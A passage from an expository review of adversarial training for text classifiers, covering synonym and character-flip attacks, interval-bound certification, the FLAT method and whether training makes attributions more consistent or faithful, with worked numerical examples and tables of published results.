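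The altered texts also may not always keep their correct labels. When people labelled original and altered film reviews for Jin and colleagues, the labels agreed 92% of the time. Samadi and Sullivan (2024), in *Evaluating Text Classification Robustness to Part-of-Speech Adversarial Examples*, cite later studies which found that synonym attacks rarely preserve meaning. One of Ren and colleagues' examples changes "this movie was funny as hell" to "this movie was laughable as hell". Training on that sentence with a positive label would teach a classifier to treat "laughable" as praise.

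### Generating examples once or throughout training

Conventional adversarial training adds word-substitution examples to the training data. One method is to attack a finished classifier once, give each altered text the label of its original, and train a new classifier on the enlarged dataset. Attacking the current model throughout training takes more computation but is closer to the min-max objective. Examples from a single attack reveal only the old classifier's weaknesses. The new classifier can learn to assign 2.0 to "splendid" and classify the stored review correctly, but replacing "superb" with another synonym might still cause an error.

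In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) attacked an LSTM trained on IMDB reviews with a genetic algorithm and fooled it on 97% of the reviews they tried. They then added 1,000 altered reviews to the 25,000 in the training set and trained a new model from scratch. The new model classified nearly all the added reviews correctly, but it was no more robust than the original on the test set.

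The number of possible edits makes this failure less surprising. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* that the median IMDB review has 10³¹ allowed combinations of substitutes, so a thousand altered reviews cover almost none of them.

Regenerating the examples with the same attack would have taken more than 12 days per pass through the training set, and training usually takes several passes. Each successful attack on a review took an average of 43.5 seconds on one graphics processor. TextFooler uses fewer queries than many earlier attacks, but it still ran the LSTM an average of 666 times per IMDB review, which comes to over 16 million runs per pass for 25,000 reviews.

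Ren and colleagues had more success with stored examples. They added up to 4,000 PWWS examples to the IMDB training data of a convolutional classifier. Accuracy rose on both unaltered and altered reviews, and robustness kept improving as they added examples. They report these gains in graphs rather than as exact numbers.

They also don't make clear whether they ran new attacks on the retrained classifier or tested it on examples made for the original one. The second test is much easier. Jin and colleagues found that a CNN correctly classified 74.9% of the altered IMDB reviews that had fooled an LSTM, and the LSTM correctly classified 84.9% of those that had fooled the CNN. Neither model had adversarial training, but a researcher who tested each one only on examples made for the other might have called both robust.

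Jin and colleagues ran new attacks on their retrained model, but only for BERT. Its accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews and from 4.0% to 8.3% on a natural language inference dataset. The attack also had to change more of the words in the film reviews, 21.0% instead of 16.7%. These gains are small, and they don't show how much a CNN or LSTM would benefit.

### Using gradients to make regeneration affordable

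Ebrahimi and colleagues found a cheaper way to choose edits. Their HotFlip method represents each character as a list of zeros with a single one, which marks the character's place in the alphabet. Replacing character a with character b at position i moves the one to a different place, so the estimated change in the loss L is the difference between two entries of the gradient:

$$\Delta L\approx\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ib}}-\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{ia}}$$

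One backward pass through the network gives this estimate for every possible replacement. The classifier uses convolutional filters over characters, followed by an LSTM, to sort AG News articles into four topics. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in one article changed its prediction from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence in the new label.

During training, Ebrahimi and colleagues regenerated the altered texts for each batch, replacing 20% of the characters at once. They compared this with random character changes and with Miyato and colleagues' embedding perturbation, adapted to characters.

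| Training | Error on unaltered articles | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Embedding perturbation | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real edits protected the classifier much more than training on embedding shifts, and the classifier also correctly classified about 47 more of the 7,600 unaltered test articles. The attack still succeeded more than two thirds of the time. The test attack was stronger than the training attack because it recalculated the gradient as it went and considered ten sequences of edits at a time. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested only replacements, although their attack can also insert and delete characters.

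These results may not carry over to whole words. HotFlip's character edits produce misspellings, and Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, cite evidence that a spell checker can easily repair such edits. They therefore adapted the gradient idea to synonyms. If v is the vector of the original word and v′ that of a candidate, the estimated change in loss is

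$$\Delta L\approx(v'-v)\cdot\nabla_{v}L$$

The earlier example of embedding perturbation used a toy recurrent classifier and a text ending in "superb". The vector for "superb" was (1.0, 0.5), and the gradient of the score was (0.8, 0.6). Replacing "superb" with "fine", at (0.4, 0.3), lowers the score by 0.60, while replacing it with "excellent", at (1.0, 0.9), raises the score by 0.24, so the attack would use "fine". Word substitution uses the same gradient as embedding perturbation, but the altered input is always a real text.

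The estimate is exact in the toy classifier because its score is linear. It is less reliable in a real network, because swapping in a synonym usually moves the word's embedding much further than the tiny shifts used in embedding perturbation. The attack therefore recalculates the gradient after each replacement. Wang and colleagues report that the attack is about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier synonym attack and about as successful.

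This speed let them generate new examples throughout training. Their loss gives equal weight to the original and altered texts and adds a penalty on the distance between the class scores for the two:

$$0.5\,L(x)+0.5\,L(x_{\mathrm{adv}})+0.5\,\|F(x)-F(x_{\mathrm{adv}})\|$$

Here F(x) is the list of class scores before the softmax. The penalty constrains only these outputs, so the classifier can still reach similar scores by relying on different words.

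Wang and colleagues tested a CNN, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM on news, encyclopaedia entries and questions. They report that adversarial training made the models more robust to attacks, whether or not the attacker could use the gradients, and largely stopped adversarial examples made for one model from fooling another. Because the other attacks were slow, they evaluated only 200 texts per dataset. At that sample size, a measured accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

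TRADES and MMA, two refinements of adversarial training that work well on images, didn't improve the results on text. This is another reason to be careful about applying findings from image classifiers to text classifiers.

### Certified training with interval bounds

When an attack fails, a better attack might still succeed. Jia and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by calculating limits on the classifier's output that hold for every allowed combination of substitutes. They use interval bound propagation, which had already worked on images. Huang and colleagues also applied it to text in 2019, according to Wang and colleagues.

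The method replaces each word with the smallest box that contains the vectors of all its substitutes. Suppose a classifier scores a one-word review as x₁ − 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the two entries of the word's vector, and labels the review positive if the score is above zero.

| Word | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| superb | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| excellent | (1.0, 0.9) | 0.55 |
| fine | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.25 |

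In the box for these words, x₁ ranges from 0.4 to 1.0 and x₂ from 0.3 to 0.9, so the score must lie between 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05 and 1.0 − 0.15 = 0.85. Since the lower limit is below zero, the method can't certify the review, even though all three words have positive scores. The lower limit combines the first entry of "fine" with the second entry of "excellent", and no word has that vector.

Training can make the box tighter. If training moved "excellent" to (1.0, 0.5), x₂ would range only from 0.3 to 0.5. The lower limit would be 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, and the certificate would hold. Jia and colleagues add a trainable layer above the fixed word vectors so that the model can learn such adjustments.

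Each later layer turns intervals for its inputs into intervals for its outputs. In an LSTM, the gates and the values they multiply are both known only as intervals. If a gate lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and the value it multiplies lies between −1 and 2, the four products of the endpoints are −0.2, 0.4, −0.6 and 1.2, so the result must lie between −0.6 and 1.2. The intervals cover all 10³¹ versions of a typical IMDB review without a search through them.

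Certified training minimises a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the upper limit on the loss. It starts with the boxes shrunk to single points and gradually enlarges them to full size. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues' certified model was 75% accurate on adversarially chosen substitutions, compared with 8% for an ordinary model and 35% for a model trained on additional altered texts.

Certified training can reduce accuracy on unaltered text because it also penalises wrong answers in parts of a box that contain no words. In the example, a classifier could get its certificate by ignoring x₂, even if x₂ carried useful information about other reviews. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that SAFER, a certified method based on random word substitutions, gained some robustness, but its accuracy on unaltered text fell from 96% to 82%. The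 researchers attribute the drop to SAFER's noise, which links many words with unrelated meanings.

Interval bounds also become looser with each layer. If each layer widened an interval by 50%, twelve layers would make it about 130 times as wide. The same paper reports that interval bounds work for shallow networks such as CNNs but gave no usable result for BERT. Its own method certified 76.45% of predictions on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews, but only against a fixed set of substitutions.

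### Robustness that comes from extreme confidence

TextFooler, PWWS and the genetic attack select edits by how they change the class probabilities. Raina and colleagues argued in 2024 that a classifier can therefore seem robust because its confidence is miscalibrated, meaning it doesn't match how often the classifier is right. Harmful substitutions still exist, but the probabilities don't guide the attack towards them.

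Suppose a long positive review has a total of 3, and deleting any one word leaves a total of at least 2. Multiplying all the classifier's weights and constants by 10 doesn't change the label of any text, but it raises the review's total to 30, and every deletion leaves at least 20. A computer using standard 32-bit numbers rounds the probabilities for all these totals to exactly 1. Every word then gets a deletion score of zero, so the ranking of the words becomes arbitrary. The gradient of the loss is also zero or close to zero, which can cause an attack that relies on gradients to fail.

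This effect could be large. When Jin and colleagues replaced the attack's word ranking with a random one, BERT's after-attack accuracy on film reviews rose by 57 percentage points, although BERT itself hadn't changed. A classifier whose deletion scores were all zero could show at least part of the same misleading gain.

Adversarial training might produce such confidence as a side effect, because greater confidence also lowers the gradient penalty. The penalty that Wang and colleagues add to their loss works against this, because multiplying all the class scores by 10 also multiplies the distance between them by 10.

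An evaluator can correct for extreme confidence by dividing the class scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. This restores the small differences that the attack relies on without changing any label. The experiments by Ebrahimi, Ren, Jin and their colleagues don't include this check, so part of the robustness they measured could be false. Certificates from interval bounds don't have this problem, because if the lower limit on a score is above zero, it stays above zero however much the classifier scales up its scores.

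Extreme confidence distorts word-deletion explanations in the same way. In the example, all the scores fall to zero even though the classifier still uses the same words.

### Edits outside the training adversary's list

Robustness to synonyms also doesn't guarantee robustness to other edits. Samadi and Sullivan attacked an ordinary convolutional classifier by replacing nouns, verbs and adjectives in IMDB reviews with a placeholder. Replacing 1% of each review's words reduced accuracy from 97% to 54%.

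That figure describes the worst cases. The researchers made 100 altered copies of each of 100 reviews and kept the 100 copies that a second network predicted were most likely to fool the classifier. In an earlier test, they deleted ten random words from each copy, and only 13% of 99,000 copies fooled the classifier. Some of the classifier's errors may also be reasonable, since losing a few adjectives can remove a review's main evidence of sentiment.

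A defence trained or certified only on synonym lists gives no guarantee against deletions. If a classifier relies on a single adjective, training can teach it to treat that adjective's synonyms alike, but removing the adjective may still change the prediction.

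## Whether a classifier gives the same reasons for a text and its altered copy

Training on word substitutions rewards a classifier for labelling an altered text correctly, whichever words it relies on. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness*, argue that a robust model should give a text and its altered copy the same label for the same reasons, and that conventional adversarial training doesn't ensure this. They tested the claim on an LSTM, a CNN and two transformers (BERT and its later variant DeBERTa).

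In one of their examples, TextFooler changed "a very bad sign" to "a very wicked sign". A CNN with conventional adversarial training still labelled the original review negative and the altered copy positive. According to integrated gradients, "bad" counted towards the negative label and "wicked" towards the positive one.

Chen and Ji are also concerned about models that classify both versions correctly. Their conventionally trained LSTM labelled both "jacquot's tosca is a treat" and the altered "jacquot's tosca is a cure" positive, but the most important word was "treat" in the original and "is" in the copy. They regard this as a hidden weakness, because a model that hasn't learned to treat a substitute like the original word may fail when the substitute appears in another sentence. In this case, though, ignoring "cure" may have been correct, because the word is weak evidence of whether a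 film is good.

### Two measures of agreement

Chen and Ji compare explanations using Kendall's tau and top-5 overlap. Tau considers every pair of words in a text. A pair is concordant if both explanations put its two words in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs, n words and no ties,

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose that a classifier gets these attributions for a positive review and a copy in which "excellent" replaces "superb":

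| Word | Original: score | Original: rank | Copy: score | Copy: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | −0.2 | 5 | −0.1 | 5 |
| plot | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| but | 0.2 | 3 | 0.1 | 4 |
| superb / excellent | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 3 |
| acting | 0.4 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Five words make ten pairs. The order changes in three of them ("superb" and "acting", "superb" and "plot", and "but" and "plot") and stays the same in the other seven, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

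Top-5 overlap is the share of the five highest-scoring words that the two explanations have in common, counting a substitute as the word it replaced. Here it is 1, as it is for any five-word text. Top-2 overlap is more informative. It is 0.5, because the top two words are "superb" and "acting" in the original and "acting" and "plot" in the copy.

A given overlap means less for a short text, because chance alone produces more overlap. Texts are roughly ten words long in TREC (questions sorted into six types), 19 in SST-2 and 250 in IMDB, where Chen and Ji cut the reviews to that length. Two random rankings of the words in a text of these lengths share, on average, half of their top five words for TREC, about a quarter for SST-2 and 2% for IMDB. An overlap of 0.89 on TREC is therefore less impressive than it would be on the other two datasets.

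For both measures, Chen and Ji compare the attributions towards each class in the two texts and then average over the classes, so a change in the predicted label doesn't by itself reverse the ranking.

### Results of conventional adversarial training

The researchers used four datasets (SST-2, IMDB, AG News and TREC) and two attacks (TextFooler and PWWS). They trained a base model, attacked it on its training texts, and then trained it on the original and altered texts together. They repeated the attack and training three to five times, each time attacking the latest version of the model. They attacked all the training texts in SST-2 and TREC, and 10,000 randomly chosen ones in each of IMDB and AG News. They then attacked each finished model on test texts and compared the explanations of its predictions for the originals and the altered copies.

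Two attacks and four datasets give 16 comparisons for the LSTM and CNN together, and another 16 for the transformers. The table shows how often consistency rose, stayed equal or fell between the base model and the conventionally trained one. Chen and Ji don't report these counts, which were tallied from their results tables, where scores are given to two decimal places.

| Models | Explainer and measure | Rose | Equal | Fell |
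|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM and CNN | Integrated gradients, tau | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| LSTM and CNN | Integrated gradients, top-5 overlap | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| LSTM and CNN | LIME, tau | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| BERT and DeBERTa | Integrated gradients, tau | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| BERT and DeBERTa | Integrated gradients, top-5 overlap | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| BERT and DeBERTa | LIME, tau | 2 | 6 | 8 |

Conventional adversarial training usually made explanations more consistent for the LSTM and CNN and less consistent for the transformers, but most of the changes were small. With integrated gradients, tau rose by an average of 0.02 for the LSTM and CNN and fell by 0.02 for the transformers. Each result comes from a single training run, so it's unclear how many of these changes would appear again if the models were retrained.

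The gains for the LSTM and CNN came almost entirely from the film-review datasets, SST-2 and IMDB. Tau rose in seven of the eight comparisons on those datasets and did not change in the other, with an average gain of 0.05. For example, the LSTM's tau on IMDB under TextFooler rose from 0.53 to 0.60. On AG News and TREC, tau rose in three comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in three. The largest fall was for the LSTM on TREC under TextFooler, from 0.62 to 0.51.

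Chen and Ji cite this fall as evidence that conventional training can make explanations less consistent. With LIME, however, tau rises from 0.20 to 0.36 for the same model and attack. Whether training made the LSTM's reasons more or less consistent on TREC therefore depends on which explainer is used to measure them.

After-attack accuracy, by contrast, rose in all 32 comparisons, sometimes substantially. BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 11.84% to 30.67%, while its tau fell from 0.39 to 0.25. A model evidently doesn't have to give the same reasons for both versions of a text to resist an attack, at least as integrated gradients measures them. This supports Chen and Ji's complaint that conventional training leaves the reasons unconstrained, but it also calls into question how much consistency matters for robustness.

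### How FLAT works

Their remedy, feature-level adversarial training (FLAT), gives each word in the vocabulary an importance score φ between 0 and 1 and trains the model to give a word and its substitute similar scores. The scores come from variational word masks, which *Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) had introduced without adversarial training.

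A mask sits between a word's embedding and the rest of the network. During training, the model keeps the embedding with probability φ and otherwise replaces it with zeros. At test time, it multiplies the embedding by φ. A small network computes φ from the embedding alone, so "bad" has the same importance in "a very bad sign" as in "not bad at all".

The classification loss alone would give the model little reason to mask anything, because more words mean more information. Chen and Ji therefore reward uncertainty about whether to keep each word, measured by the entropy of its mask:

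$$H(\varphi)=-\varphi\log\varphi-(1-\varphi)\log(1-\varphi)$$

Entropy is highest at φ = 0.5, where it equals 0.69. At φ = 0.9 it is 0.33, so raising a word's importance from 0.5 to 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.37 times a coefficient β. Training will raise the importance that far only if the word improves classification enough to outweigh the penalty. Words that don't affect classification stay near 0.5, useful words move towards 1, and harmful words move towards 0.

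In the 2020 experiments, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews scored its most important words above 0.8, including rare ones such as "funnest" and "craveable", and scored the most frequent words at about 0.5. The masks also raised accuracy slightly, from 88.39% to 90.07% for an LSTM on IMDB. When Chen and Ji gave the CNN and LSTM only the two most important words of each text, the models made the same prediction as on the full text about 80% of the time.

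FLAT trains such a model on original and altered texts and adds a penalty for each replaced word:

$$\gamma\sum_{i:\,x_i\neq x'_i}\left|\varphi_{x_i}-\varphi_{x'_i}\right|$$

Here x_i is the original word, x′_i is its substitute and γ is the strength of the penalty. If "superb" has an importance of 0.9 and "excellent" 0.5, the penalty for the pair is 0.4γ. Each word has the same score in every text, so a correction learned from one review applies wherever "excellent" occurs. If a model learned only from adversarial examples, the correction might work only in similar sentences.

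The penalty makes the model give both words equal importance, but they can still push the prediction in opposite directions. "Bad" and "wicked" could each have an importance of 0.9 while the rest of the CNN treats one as negative and the other as positive. The classification loss on the altered text has to correct that, as in conventional training.

FLAT also favours consistent attributions directly. Under integrated gradients, a word's score is roughly φ times what it would be if the same gradients were applied to its full embedding. Each unchanged word has the same multiplier in the original and the copy, and the penalty gives a replacement word nearly the same multiplier as the word it replaces. If the multipliers vary widely across words, they make the two rankings more similar even when the gradients differ. The model itself does change, since its later layers receive the scaled embeddings,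 but some of the gain in tau would probably occur for any masked model.

### How much FLAT improved robustness and consistency

Models trained with FLAT had higher after-attack accuracy and higher tau than conventionally trained models in all 32 comparisons. The table lists some results for the LSTM and CNN, giving after-attack accuracy first and then tau under integrated gradients.

| Model, dataset and attack | Base | Conventional | FLAT |
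|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, SST-2, TextFooler | 5.05% / 0.46 | 12.36% / 0.49 | 17.76% / 0.58 |
| LSTM, IMDB, TextFooler | 0.16% / 0.53 | 29.18% / 0.60 | 31.38% / 0.66 |
| LSTM, TREC, TextFooler | 44.40% / 0.62 | 51.20% / 0.51 | 55.20% / 0.68 |
| CNN, SST-2, TextFooler | 1.98% / 0.46 | 2.53% / 0.52 | 37.07% / 0.70 |
| CNN, SST-2, PWWS | 8.29% / 0.53 | 12.63% / 0.57 | 14.83% / 0.58 |
| CNN, AG News, PWWS | 18.86% / 0.57 | 33.21% / 0.56 | 71.37% / 0.91 |

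The CNN's results on SST-2 under TextFooler and on AG News under PWWS are unusually good. Over the 16 comparisons for the two older designs, FLAT's median improvement over conventional training was 3.8 percentage points in after-attack accuracy and 0.06 in tau. FLAT hardly affected accuracy on unaltered text. On SST-2 with TextFooler examples, the LSTM scored 84.79% under FLAT, compared with 84.40% for the base model and 82.32% under conventional training. The CNN scored 83.09% under FLAT, compared with 84.18% for the base model and 82.15% under conventional training.

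The results also seem to vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the method. Under the PWWS attack on SST-2, the CNN trained with FLAT on TextFooler examples kept 42.56% accuracy, while the one trained with FLAT on PWWS examples kept only 14.83%. One would expect the second model to do better, because it was trained on examples from that attack.

Tuning may account for some of this. According to UVa-NLP's *FLAT*, the code for the paper, users should search for β and γ between 0.0001 and 1,000, and the best values vary between models and datasets. Conventional training has neither coefficient, so FLAT had more settings to tune. Chen and Ji chose settings by accuracy on the unaltered test set, which makes those accuracies slightly optimistic but shouldn't directly favour FLAT under attack. They ran the attacks with default settings and don't report checking for the extreme confidence that can make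 a classifier seem robust.

The ablation, which removes parts of the method to see which matter, covers only the LSTM on SST-2 under TextFooler. Accuracy after the attack was 17.76% with the full method, 9.99% without the importance penalty, 8.18% without the entropy term and 8.35% without either. Without the entropy term, all the masks moved close to 1, so the model never learned which words were important.

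With both terms removed and all the masks close to 1, FLAT is nearly the same as conventional adversarial training, but conventional training scored 12.36%, four points more than the stripped-down FLAT. If two nearly equivalent methods can differ by four points, the full method's 5.4-point lead over conventional training is weaker evidence than it first appears. The best value of γ was only 0.001, so a gap of 0.4 between two words' importance adds 0.0004 to the loss. A term this small could have nearly doubled after-attack accuracy, but that would be surprising.

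Chen and Ji report only accuracy for the ablation, so it doesn't show whether the penalty, the masks or both made the explanations more consistent. They also don't test a model with masks but no adversarial examples.

They also tried a simpler way to make synonyms equally important. They sorted the vocabulary of AG News into 10 to 50 groups of similar words and gave each group a single mask in a CNN. After-attack accuracy was between 1.20% and 1.92%, well below the base CNN's 8.74%. This is a weak test of the idea that synonyms should share an importance score, because the vocabulary has 21,821 words. Even 50 groups would average over 400 words each, most of which can't be synonyms.

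### Attacks that the training did not include

If consistent reasons protect a model against substitutes in new contexts, they should also help against attacks not used in training. Chen and Ji ran six other attacks on the SST-2 models trained on TextFooler examples. The improved genetic attack can replace the same word more than once, PSO takes its substitutes from a lexical database, and Clare and BAE get theirs from a language model that fills in blanks. The table gives accuracy after each attack, in per cent.

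| Attack | LSTM: base | LSTM: conventional | LSTM: FLAT | CNN: base | CNN: conventional | CNN: FLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 11.64 | 15.38 | 20.48 | 8.29 | 8.68 | 42.56 |
| Genetic | 20.26 | 25.65 | 33.44 | 20.32 | 16.42 | 55.02 |
| Improved genetic | 9.83 | 17.02 | 24.22 | 7.85 | 6.26 | 46.35 |
| PSO | 5.88 | 5.60 | 6.53 | 5.60 | 5.60 | 10.38 |
| Clare | 3.02 | 3.90 | 5.55 | 1.48 | 1.04 | 17.57 |
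| BAE | 36.52 | 36.35 | 39.87 | 37.12 | 35.48 | 48.38 |

FLAT did best against every attack, but it protected the LSTM much less against PSO, Clare and BAE than against the genetic attacks and PWWS. Its benefit therefore depends on where the substitute words come from.

The conventionally trained models fit Chen and Ji's argument less well. On SST-2, conventional training raised the CNN's tau from 0.46 to 0.52, yet the CNN became more vulnerable to four of the six new attacks. It lowered BERT's tau from 0.35 to 0.33 and DeBERTa's from 0.64 to 0.60, yet both became slightly more robust to all six. These changes are small and come from one dataset, but they suggest that a rise in consistency doesn't reliably indicate broader robustness. FLAT raises both consistency and robustness, but it also changes the model in other ways, so its results don't show that consistency causes robustness.

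### When the prediction changes too

Consistency scores partly reflect how often the attack succeeded. TextFooler reduced the base CNN's accuracy on SST-2 from 84.18% to 1.98%, so it flipped about 98% of the model's correct predictions. It flipped about 55% of those made by the CNN trained with FLAT. Most of the base model's scores therefore compare explanations of a right and a wrong answer, which one would expect to differ, while many of the FLAT model's scores compare explanations of two right answers.

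Suppose that tau averages 0.75 when the prediction stays the same and 0.50 when it flips, however the model was trained. A model whose prediction flips on 98% of pairs would average 0.51, and one whose prediction flips on 55% would average 0.61. That rise of 0.10 would come only from fewer predictions flipping. The actual rise was 0.24, from 0.46 to 0.70, so on these invented figures the attack's lower success rate would explain less than half of it.

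Chen and Ji don't report consistency separately for pairs with the same prediction and pairs with different predictions, so their averages don't separate the two effects. They say they used all test texts and their adversarial counterparts, and the attack failed for some of the pairs they show, but they don't explain how they treated failed attacks when computing the averages. The instructions with their code cover training and attacks but not how to calculate consistency.

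Conventional training made every model more robust, yet tau fell in 12 of the 32 comparisons. In those cases, explanations agreed less even though predictions probably agreed more, so the success rate can't account for every change in tau.

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, draw the opposite conclusion from a high tau. They consider only altered copies that flip the prediction. They argue that the model's reasoning must have changed because its answer did, so a faithful explanation should change too. They convert a rank correlation similar to tau into a distance, 1 − (τ + 1)/2, and count a larger distance in the explainer's favour. For the base CNN on SST-2, nearly every pair flips and tau is 0.46. FLAT's supporters would see that tau as a fault in the model, while Manna and Sett would worry more about the explainer if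 tau were 0.9 than they would at 0.46.

Their test has a weakness too, because a prediction can flip without changing how the words rank by importance. When TextFooler changed "superb acting" to "splendid performance" in the earlier example, the label flipped, but the adjective still ranked first, the noun second and "slow" last. A perfectly faithful explanation would give both texts the same ranking and so get a distance of zero, the worst possible result. The words' scores changed, but rank correlation measures only their order.

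### Different copies for different models

Chen and Ji's experiments use a separate set of altered texts for each model. TextFooler might change "bad" to "wicked" to fool the base CNN but need three other replacements to fool the CNN trained with FLAT. Each model's consistency score is therefore measured on different pairs of texts.

The bias could make an adversarially trained model's explanations look either less or more consistent than they are. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler had to change more words to fool an adversarially trained BERT, and more changes probably make two explanations less alike. This could hide an improvement in consistency, and it might account for some of the falls among the transformers. But a robust model may also force the attack to try less harmful words, which could make its explanations look more stable. Giving every model the same altered texts would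 remove this difference, though some of the texts would then not fool some of the models.

### Instability that comes from the explainer

Chen and Ji treat attributions as a record of the model's reasons and explicitly set aside whether the explainer is reliable. In *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, Tang, Chen and Ji (2022) examined whether the model or the explainer causes explanations to change. They used a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on the same four datasets, with LIME and two methods based on Shapley values, which divide credit fairly among the members of a team. Adding random noise to the word embeddings lowered both tau and top-5 overlap. Neither measure changed when they added noise to the model's output probabilities, which leaves the model out of the process. They concluded that the model is probably the main source of unstable explanations.

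The second part of this experiment may be a weak test of LIME's stability. In Tang and colleagues' formula, the noise has one value for each class. If the same noise applies to all the altered copies that LIME runs through the classifier, it shifts and rescales every output equally, and as long as the rescaling is positive, LIME's ranking of the words can't change. LIME would then look perfectly stable even if it were unstable in other respects.

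The choice of explainer appears to affect tau a great deal, even for the same model. For the base LSTM on AG News under TextFooler, tau was 0.76 with integrated gradients and 0.27 with LIME. For the base CNN on TREC, it was 0.68 with integrated gradients and 0.27 with LIME. LIME's scores come from 1,000 randomly chosen pairs and those of integrated gradients from all of them, but this can hardly account for such large gaps. LIME's random sampling is a likely cause, since small errors can easily reorder words that barely affect the prediction.

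The choice of similarity measure adds further uncertainty. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) searched for small edits that would change LIME's explanation of a small transformer's prediction without changing the predicted class. They counted a search as successful once the similarity of the two explanations fell to a set threshold. At a threshold of 30%, searches succeeded on 95% of short social media posts with a measure they call Kendall's tau distance, but on only 2% with the Jaccard index, which compares the words in the two explanations but ignores their order.

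These figures don't show that Chen and Ji's tau is equally oversensitive. Burger and colleagues give a formula that counts the positions at which two ranked lists have different words. In the five-word example, only "slow" keeps its position, so this measure would give a similarity of 0.2 instead of 0.4. Moving one word from the bottom of a long list to the top would shift every other word by one place and reduce the similarity to zero, but it would barely lower tau. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) also suggests that Kendall's tau may work better for explainers that are less unstable than LIME. If so, integrated gradients gives the more informative of Chen and Ji's two sets of scores.

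### The same bad reason twice

Even a perfect measure of consistency wouldn't show whether a model's reasons are good. Suppose that "sign" were common in the negative reviews of a training set. A CNN might label both "a very bad sign" and "a very wicked sign" negative because of "sign", with attributions of 0.70 for that word, 0.10 for "very", 0.05 for "a" and 0.02 for "bad" or "wicked". The synonym attack would fail because it changed a word that barely affects the prediction, and the explanation would be the same both times, so tau would be 1. But the reason would be a bad one, because the model would also label "a very good sign" negative.

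FLAT's importance penalty doesn't rule this out. It is zero whether "bad" and "wicked" both have an importance of 0.9 or both have an importance of 0.1. Only the classification loss favours the higher scores, and only if the words improve predictions on the training data. If "sign" predicts the label equally well there, the classification loss does little to favour "bad".

Chen and Ji checked whether FLAT's importance scores merely reflect how often a word occurs or how often an attack replaces it. For the LSTM on SST-2, the scores' correlations with these two frequencies were −0.03 and 0.09, so neither explains the scores. The correlations don't show whether the words with high scores are the ones a person would choose. The word clouds and heat maps in the two papers look sensible, with words such as "funnest" and "treat" at the top, but they show only a few chosen cases.

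## Whether adversarial training makes explanations more faithful

Explanations of a text and its altered copy can agree and still be wrong about the model. Two studies tested whether adversarial training makes explanations more faithful. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) found that it raised faithfulness scores. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) found no consistent effect and argued that such scores can't be used to compare models. Both studies tested BERT and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with an improved training procedure, but no CNNs or LSTMs. Their results may not carry over to these older designs, since Chen and Ji's consistency scores usually rose for LSTMs and CNNs but fell for transformers.

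### A cheap attack for training

Yoo and Qi's attack, A2T (short for "Attacking to Training"), resembles TextFooler but needs less computation. It ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each embedding, which takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas TextFooler deletes each word in turn to find the important ones. A2T also uses a smaller model to check similarity of meaning. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. According to the appendix of *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, A2T may replace at most 10% of a text's words and, during training, query the classifier at most 200 times per text.

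Training starts with one pass through the original texts, followed by three passes that add adversarial examples. Before each of these three, A2T attacks the current model until it has produced new examples equal in number to 20% of the training set.

For BERT on IMDB, adversarial training reduced A2T's success rate from 42.9% to 12.7% and TextFooler's from 85.0% to 66.0%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose slightly, from 93.97% to 94.49%. On Yelp reviews, however, TextFooler's success rate against BERT rose from 55.9% to 57.9%.

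### Deleting the words that LIME ranks highest

To measure faithfulness, Yoo and Qi deleted the words that LIME ranked as most important and recorded how far the model's confidence fell. Their measure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which for one text is

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[f(x)-f(x_{(k)})\right]$$

Here f is the probability of the correct label, and x₍ₖ₎ is the text without its k top-ranked words. A high score means that deleting only a few of those words lowers the model's confidence in the correct label.

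The classifier from the TextFooler example adds 2.0 for "superb" and 0.5 for "acting" and subtracts 1.0 for "slow". It gives "slow plot but superb acting" a 0.82 probability of being positive. Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.38, and deleting "acting" as well lowers it to 0.27. With K = 2, the drops from the original probability are 0.44 and 0.55, and their sum divided by three is 0.33.

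Yoo and Qi used K = 10 and 1,000 test texts from each of three sentiment datasets. LIME ran the classifier on 1,000 altered copies of each text. They also tested a variant of A2T in which BERT proposes the substitutes by filling in blanks, and two ordinary ways of adding training texts. Back-translation translates texts into German and back, and SSMBA generates new variants of them. Each table cell gives the AOPC for BERT and then for RoBERTa, apparently in percentage points.

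| Training | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.78 / 0.35 | 33.43 / 0.01 | 12.78 / −1.09 |
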